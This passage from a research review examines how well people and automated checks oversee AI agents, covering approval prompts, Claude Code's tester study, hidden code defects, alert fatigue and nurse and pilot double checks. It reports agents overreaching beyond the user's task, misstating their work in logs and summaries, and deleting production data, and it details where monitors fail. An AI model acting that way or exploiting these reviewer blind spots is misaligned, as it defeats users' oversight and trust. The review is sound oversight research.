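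The evidence that people spoiled good work is stronger for the plans. Three of the six plans scored 5 out of 5 before editing, and their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 afterward. For the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and then let the assistant run. But editing the plan was the only way to fix the currency exchange, because the plan had put two transactions into a step that could produce only one action. Someone approving actions could see that a transaction was missing but couldn't add it. Even with editing, only 10% to 13% got that task right.

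People who both edited the plan and approved each action got 56% right, not clearly better than the 54% with no involvement. They also found the work more demanding, and involvement at either stage made people less confident in that stage. So having more control doesn't always make people feel more in control, although Zhou and colleagues' participants expected it to.

These tasks needed only two to four actions, so the results are little evidence about long jobs where errors build up. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models. But people may well alter correct plans in longer tasks and with newer models too.

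### Other ways to divide the decisions

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent with 48 people working on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but with a smaller improvement in people's interventions. Participants' comments suggested that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement.

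*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares two ways for people to block overreach, meaning agent actions that the user's task doesn't call for. Among the first 94 participants, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered prompts as actions came up. Those who answered prompts still approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%).

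Both experiments changed the kind of decision people made as well as its timing, so neither result settles how often to stop an agent. The results do suggest that people fail to stop many bad actions even when those actions are shown to them directly.

### Checks that look in the wrong place

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people found and fixed errors in an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code had a defect that the automatic tests missed, in two it visibly failed the tests, and in two it was correct. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

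People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five people produced evidence of a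 defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

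After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking in about 92% of cases both before and after, so the gain came from better checks rather than more frequent ones. Practice may explain part of the gain, because no comparison group did the second round without seeing results. But feedback had also helped people in the vigilance experiments, and here it apparently helped them choose what to test.

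A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily come from chance differences in who they were or which tasks they got. If the effect is real, it counts against frequent checks on a reliable agent, since most checks would find correct work and people's alertness would fade.

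### A clearer display

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to help people oversee an agent by changing what it showed them. The team ran three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser and shows a log of its actions beside screenshots.

In the first study, people supervised the agent as it worked and could step in at any time. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes and 10 of 12 at comparing aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

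The second study tested three kinds of summary for completed tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages that kind of judgement.

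The third study compared the ordinary display with one that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the log and screenshots. People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy changed little, from 73% to 77%. People who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

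The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They also rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. The study is too small to rule out a modest improvement in the catch rate, but a manager who judged the new display by speed or confidence would have thought it better at preventing errors than these results suggest.

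### When the agent writes the report

The new display could also repeat errors from the agent's log. The researchers prepared its checklist by hand but followed the log, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They think these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. In the first study, too, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the cart contained only two.

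*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two runs in which the agent's final answer conflicted with what the page showed at the time. In one, the page showed a status of "pending". Anyone who opened the page could have seen the conflict. These were hand-picked failures, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Suppose an agent can't open one of the ten invoices and doesn't mention it. A person who reads its summary after every row is no more likely to learn about the problem than someone who reads it once at the end. Comparing the number of rows with the number of invoices would reveal it. Shi and DiFranzo add that a summary can hide when the decisive action happened, and that the same system may both explain and validate its own work. Asking the agent to recheck its work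 therefore gives the reviewer little independent evidence unless the reviewer knows what the agent tested and can read the result.

### When people improve an AI's results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve an AI's results. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations did generally beat people working without AI, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that teams do worse than either alone.

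The average combines two opposite effects. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Most of the experiments concerned single decisions, so they are an imperfect guide to long jobs, but He and colleagues' results look similar. Approving every step helped most with the trip, which the assistant nearly always got wrong, and if anything hurt with flights, which it nearly always got right.

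A checkpoint is therefore most useful when the reviewer can judge the work better than the agent can do it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, which suggests choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the work.

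## Approval prompts in coding agents and other frequent warnings

In the experiments with approval at every step, people made a few dozen decisions at most. Programmers who use a coding agent may answer hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands such as running tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes what happened when one of the prompts was for a dangerous command.

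### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

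Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a model that decides whether to block each action. The check blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts are enough to complete the table.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
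| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding them as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been independent of the automated check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level.

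### How far to trust the figures

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a file. Programmers might read more carefully when their own work is at risk. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and a dangerous command that had nothing to do with the task should have been easier to notice than a plausible one. Their skill also matters, because someone who can't read shell commands has little chance of catching a bad one. The article calls them professional testers, while a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them paid developers.

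Planting one command per session keeps danger realistically rare, but each person then gives only one yes-or-no result. The fall from 17% to 5% therefore compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, and they might have done just as badly at the fifth prompt. The overall rate of 13.6% doesn't depend on this comparison, and with so many testers its sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

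Even if repetition caused the whole fall, it explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many prompts.

People catch many more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. They knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. Over 40,000 runs, the average player caught two-thirds of the dangerous commands. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, and only about one in five players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so expectation can't explain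 the whole gap between 66% and 13.6%, but the gap fits the search experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare.

The automated check's 89% also depends on which commands it is tested on. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

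*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested the check on two sets of tasks, and Claude Code still did harm in 14.8% of tasks in one set and 62.7% in the other. Replacing the check with a system that looks at a command's observed effects, instead of only its text, cut these rates to 10.0% and 6.9%. The automated check can therefore do far worse than 89% on commands whose danger doesn't show in the text, and people who see only the text have the same problem.

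### Prompts and plans in everyday use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve them without reading. But if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, so the approval rate alone shows little about how carefully people read.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. One explanation is that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Another is that a plan contains more to object to. If a plan combines 16 choices, and people would independently object to each one 3% of the time, they will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of plans without being any more attentive.

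Plans also differ from prompts in other ways. A user can change a plan before the agent has done any work, so rejecting it wastes little, and many rejections may reflect a change of mind. Rejecting a plan doesn't always improve the work, since participants in He and colleagues' study made some good plans worse. Plans also tend to contain more information than prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. To find out whether people catch more faults in plans, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a plan for some users and in a single action for others.

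Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear, with some reports in both groups. These reports can't show how often prompts prevented damage.

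Experienced users let Claude Code run for longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They have in effect moved from answering prompts to monitoring continuously, and the report doesn't show whether they catch more errors that way.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

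This comparison is weak because users chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database may keep manual approval on because the work is risky, which would raise the manual figure even if the prompts were helping. Careful people may also prefer manual approval, which would lower the figure. And since many users have rules that skip the prompts, some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without anyone being asked to approve them.

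The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose that in every 10,000 sessions of each mode, ten were seriously harmful and all ten were flagged, but the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions in total and 417 automated ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The reported gap is consistent with the result from the 1,053 testers but adds little evidence for it.

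### When asking less often catches as much

If people miss more dangerous actions because they see too many prompts, asking less often might not reduce the number they catch. Suppose an agent's prompts cover a share *s* of dangerous actions, and the person catches a share *d* of those. The share caught overall is then *s* × *d*. If the agent asks about every action and a tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the overall share is 5%. If asking less often keeps the catch rate at 17%, the prompts need to cover only about 29% of dangerous actions to match that, since 29% × 17% ≈ 5%.

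This calculation assumes that people who see few prompts would keep catching 17%, the rate for testers early in an ordinary session. Nobody has shown that they would. The 5% also applies only after 50 or more prompts. Over the whole study, testers caught 13.6%, so the rarer prompts would have to cover 80% of dangerous actions for people to catch as many.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that seeing fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. In its full sample of 113 people, those who had set standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Eighteen prompts are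 probably too few to wear anyone out, so cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful could still help.

Choosing which actions to ask about should help more than cutting the number of prompts at random. The filter in Anthropic's earlier article flagged 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a filter with those rates would show the person about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous. Judging by the browser game, people would probably catch far more than 17% when dangerous prompts are that common. They would need to, because their approval would override the filter's warning. In the 1,053-tester study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automated check would have blocked, though they weren't told that it had flagged them.

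### What the prompt shows

A better approval prompt can help people catch more unsafe actions without changing how often they see one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or denied 12 actions, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send report.csv to the auditor, who was an approved recipient. Several steps earlier, the agent had filled that file with raw invoice rows.

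| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the consequence summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the full log and the summary could be due to chance. When an action depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

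The better prompts take longer to answer, though. A person can answer about 49 prompts with the summary in the time it takes to answer 100 with the short description. If dangerous actions are spread evenly and the agent runs the other 51 actions without asking, the person catches about 37% of the dangerous actions with the summary, compared with 45% when using the short description for all 100. So the slower prompts are worth using when they cover the riskiest actions, or when answering a short prompt for every action would exhaust the person.

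People don't always use extra information either. Players of the browser game most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved the command.

### Reminders in clinics

Doctors have dealt with frequent computer prompts for much longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The software reminded them about things like vaccinations and cancer screening, and warned them about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them, but accepted almost none of the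 drug warnings.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. If that relationship is causal, adding a second reminder raises the number accepted per visit by 40%, a third raises it slightly, and a fourth lowers it. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit, roughly the number at which total acceptances would peak. In the invented example of repeated readings, the number of faults caught also rose and then fell.

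Repeats of the same reminder for the same patient made up about a quarter of all reminders. When their share rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode it again in 88% of cases, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. This looks like strong dependence between checks, but a reminder that was irrelevant the first time is often still irrelevant when it repeats.

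Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a reminder over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of the six new reminders they could follow. That reminder was for flu vaccination, which patients are more likely to have had elsewhere by late in the season. Clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer reminders. The problem seems to have been too many uninformative reminders at once, which suggests removing repeats before redesigning the display.

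These results show how often clinicians accepted alerts and reminders, not how often they caught errors. Many overrides are medically correct, but there were more than a million alerts, too many for the researchers to review to find out which. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit may also have had patients less suited to the standard advice, although the analysis adjusted for how many conditions patients had.

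### Security warnings and the brain

Experiments show that people quickly begin to habituate to computer security warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked the decline in attention for longer. Fifteen people viewed images in a scanner on five consecutive days, including 40 warnings that were each shown four times a day. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

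In a three-week field experiment by the same team, 102 students downloaded and rated three phone apps each weekday. The researchers told them never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as charging their credit card, and tested them on the list beforehand. Students who broke the rule too often risked losing course credit. The share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its colours, symbols or animation kept changing.

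The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so showing warnings rarely may not be enough to prevent habituation. Some of the decline may have come from students learning that nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app. But students in both groups could learn that, so the 21-percentage-point gap between the groups is better evidence that students paid less attention to the unchanging warning. After a day or more without warnings, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about twice as high, though this effect was borderline.

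Few experiments vary how often a message appears, but Vance and colleagues describe one from 2014 by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that tested four frequencies. When the message appeared often, people were only a third as likely to notice a change in it immediately. The 1,053 testers showed a similar fall, from 17% to 5%.

People also become habituated to warnings they have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, showed people an ordinary notification many times and then a security warning once. People paid less attention to the warning and obeyed it less often, especially when it looked like the notification. The researchers attribute this to the resemblance, not to fatigue. In three later experiments, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found that giving warnings a different look or a different way to respond reduced this effect.

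This may help explain why so many of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, which appeared in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones before it. An agent can vary the look of its prompts without identifying dangerous actions, but it needs a filter that detects those actions to make only their prompts stand out.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. Approval requests arrive faster than users can assess them, so users stop reading closely. They also get less practice at the work because the agent does it, which makes them less able to recognise mistakes.

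They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when training the next model, tired users' approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The model will then produce more of these, and users will examine its work even less.

The paper's evidence for lost attention is fairly good. Its evidence for lost skill comes partly from programmers' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of AI use, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still running. That difference is real,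 but people may still learn to supervise agents better, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did after seeing their results.

Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring approval for consequential actions, letting the agent act freely within set limits, and having people review related changes together. They would also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break or retraining. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

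Anthropic made the automated check the default, but it still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems. The catch rates in its own study raise some doubt about how much protection this offers, but even a poor check can be worthwhile when the possible loss is large. Under the earlier rule for steps that nobody can undo, a 15-second prompt for an action with a 1% chance of being wrong is worthwhile if a mistake would set people back by more than about two and a half hours of work, assuming a catch rate of 17%. With a 5% catch rate, the threshold is a little over eight hours. Losing a production database would usually set people back by far more than that.

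## Double checks in hospitals, cockpits and software inspection

Nurses confirm doses with a colleague, pilots read checklists to each other, and software engineers inspect one another's specifications. These practices predate AI agents, and some of their lessons don't carry over to automation because most of the work being checked is human. A first officer may hesitate to correct a captain for fear of giving offense, which isn't a concern with a program. People's mistakes also tend to be scattered, whereas an agent can repeat one mistake in every row of a table. Lessons about why checkers miss errors should carry over better, because someone who expects the work to be right, or assumes that a colleague will catch any mistake, can miss a fault whether a person or a machine made it.

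### One nurse or two

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted two errors in the care of a simulated patient and recorded whether nurses caught them. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check.

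| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Caught with a double check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose. Seven of those 21 pairs caught it, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs in the other group, so chance could explain the difference.

The benefit of double checking also looks too large. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses and 54% of wrong drugs, two nurses checking independently should catch about 17% and 79%, but the pairs caught more of both. The choice of drugs may partly explain this. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, who reviewed the trial in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), point out that nurses may check insulin more carefully than midazolam whatever the policy is.

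Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Judging whether the prescription itself makes sense is a different task, which takes critical thinking. This distinction helps explain why the wrong dose was so much harder to catch. The prescription was wrong for the patient's weight, so two nurses who carefully compared the syringe with the prescription would both have passed the dose. In the same way, a reviewer can confirm that an agent followed its plan without noticing that the plan was wrong.

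A more recent trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), avoids the problem with the drugs by having the same nurses use both methods. In simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs and had 640 chances to catch an error. They caught 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% when two nurses each checked separately. The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

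Two nurses who each caught 66% of errors and missed them independently would have caught 89% between them. The shortfall from that figure corresponds to a dependence of 49% on Swain and Guttmann's scale, almost exactly the 50% they had guessed for high dependence. Some of the shortfall came from social loafing, psychologists' term for making less effort when others share the task, rather than from both nurses overlooking the same things. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

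Double checking had no clear benefit for these newer nurses, who caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs. More experienced nurses caught 63% alone and 83% in pairs. This difference in benefit is larger than chance would usually produce, but there is no obvious reason why experience would help only in pairs. A manager who adds a second reviewer to an agent's work should at least measure whether the first reviewer becomes less careful.

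### Checks on real wards

Nurses generally follow double-check procedures in trials but often don't on ordinary wards. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most drugs independently, without hearing from the first nurse what to expect. Of the 3,563 doses that needed this check, 36 received it. For 3,296 (93%), the first nurse shared details such as the drug's name, which primed the second nurse to see what the first had seen. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

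Errors were about as common with a double check as without one, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses respectively. The count includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so it doesn't mean that most children got the wrong medicine. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which adds up to roughly 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital.

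Primed checks therefore seem to have achieved little, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because nurses decided which checks to skip. If they skipped checks on doses that looked easy, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, so checking could have helped even though the error rates were equal. The observers also saw only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether independence would have helped.

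The same problem affects the more encouraging results. For drugs that didn't require a double check, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. This may be because people know when they need help, but nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and so may have had more time to prepare the dose carefully. The analysis adjusted for multitasking and a dozen other factors, but it could hardly adjust for how difficult a particular dose seemed to the nurse. Koyama and colleagues describe a Finnish study of 1,058 doses with the same weakness, in which the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double check.

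### Why the second check loses its independence

The hospital's policy explained independent checking in detail and included a flow chart, so vague instructions can't be the whole problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, describes primed checks as a way to get the two signatures the rules required. One nurse said of a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse was probably correct, and when nearly every check confirms what people already believe, doing it properly seems pointless.

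*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking. It also warns that a signed double check doesn't necessarily mean anyone checked independently. In a simulation called the *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

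People may also skip the steps that need the most thought. Across 2,000 observed doses at another children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time on 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% of the time when they had to calculate a dose. An independent calculation means starting again from the patient's weight, which takes more effort than comparing a name with a label.

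Two nurses can make the same mistake even when they work separately. ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind from errors caused by a poor display or the task itself. A colleague is unlikely to repeat the first kind, but if the decimal point on a label is hard to see, both nurses will probably misread the number.

### What the reviews conclude

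Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. None of the 13 measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checks reduce errors.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients in Australia. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. In a time-and-motion study on a geriatric ward, using a second nurse added about 17 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses. At that rate, preventing one recorded error takes about 20 hours of nursing time. The true figure is probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary reports, which leave out most errors. But errors also became rarer on all the wards during the trial,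 so the nurses may have been more careful because they were taking part.

*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, a reply from ISMP, ISMP Canada's American counterpart, agrees that good studies are scarce but defends judicious use of double checks. Both positions fit the evidence, since 13 mostly weak studies can't show whether double checks work. The studies do give reason to doubt a rule that applies the same check to thousands of routine doses.

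### Pilots who look without seeing

In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) describe 60 ordinary flights that Berman, an airline pilot, observed from a spare seat in the cockpit. Berman recorded every deviation from the airlines' written procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

| Where pilots departed from procedure | Recorded | Corrected | Share corrected |
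| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Total | 899 | 161 | 18% |

The 18% isn't a catch rate, because Berman could see whether pilots corrected a deviation but not whether they had noticed it. Many deviations were also too trivial to mention. The largest group was 211 late or omitted callouts, most of them "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levelled off. In simulator studies, pilots who didn't challenge an error most often said they had seen it but thought it minor. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated from procedure in well under 1% of opportunities.

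However, some of the uncorrected deviations mattered. Pilots corrected only 32 of the 62 cases in which they had set up aircraft systems wrongly. On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman examined for consequences, 44 of 518 deviations led to an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or a badly set system. In eight of the 11 approaches that were unstable at some point, the crew landed even though the aircraft was still unstable at the height where the rules required them to abandon the approach.

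Rank affected who spoke up. When monitoring, captains corrected 28% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers corrected 12%. Rank should not be a barrier when people check a machine's work, although an inexperienced user may still defer to an agent that sounds confident.

The checklist results are more relevant to agents. Pilots usually set the switches in a fixed order from memory and then use a checklist to confirm the most important ones. The checklist is supposed to catch mistakes made in the first step, but it comes moments later and often the same person does both. In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said it was correctly set when it wasn't. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who glances over an air panel with six switches and two rotary selectors. When the checklist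 reaches "Pressurization?", the pilot looks at one of the selectors and replies, "Set."

Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations. A pilot who remembers setting the switch may be remembering an earlier flight. The switch has also been in the right position on so many flights that a brief glance can seem to confirm it even when it is wrong. The spoken answer may become automatic with repetition. Pilots get no warning that their checks have become careless, because the switch is nearly always right and nothing happens when they fail to look. Dismukes and Berman call these explanations somewhat speculative, and Berman could see only which way a pilot's head was turned, not where the pilot was looking. The explanations are consistent with the experiments in which people missed rare targets.

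A reliable machine can lead people to stop checking independently. Pilots should say "1,000 feet to go" before an automatic chime sounds, so that the crew has two separate reminders. They missed the call about a third of the time, often because they spoke only after the chime. When pilots wait for the chime, both reminders depend on someone having set the altitude correctly, even though the spoken call is meant to expose a wrong setting.

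Some pilots had found ways to make themselves look at what they were checking. One first officer pointed to each item on the overhead panel while reading it out. Another stopped after entering a change in the flight computer so that the captain could verify it, and the crew did this for every entry during the rest of the flight. These habits make it harder to do existing checks without paying attention. Hospitals have tested a similar idea in a simulated medication check, where replacing a general reminder with a specific instruction to check the patient's identification improved detection of identification errors by 65 percentage points.

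### Nine teams and one document

Software engineers have tried keeping the checkers completely apart. In *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai (1990) proposed that several teams inspect the same requirements document separately and then pool the faults they find. A requirements document sets out what a program should do, so a fault in it can spread to everything built from it.

Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, tested the method by planting a known number of faults in a document and giving it to nine independent teams. The detection rate was low, as in their earlier results, but pooling the teams' findings improved it. Performance varied between teams, and some classes of fault were harder to find than others.

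A pooled list can't be shorter than any one team's list, so some gain is nearly guaranteed. The size of the gain depends on how much the lists overlap. Nine independent teams that each find 30% of the faults will together find about 96%, but if no team can find 40% of the faults and each finds half of the rest, the nine will find only about 60%. Schneider and colleagues observed that some faults were harder to find than others, which brings real inspections closer to the second case.

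Nine teams also do nine times the work. To find out how much of the gain comes from independence, researchers would have to compare the teams with one team that spent nine times as long on the document. The pooled list will also contain every team's false alarms, which someone has to filter out to avoid changing correct requirements.

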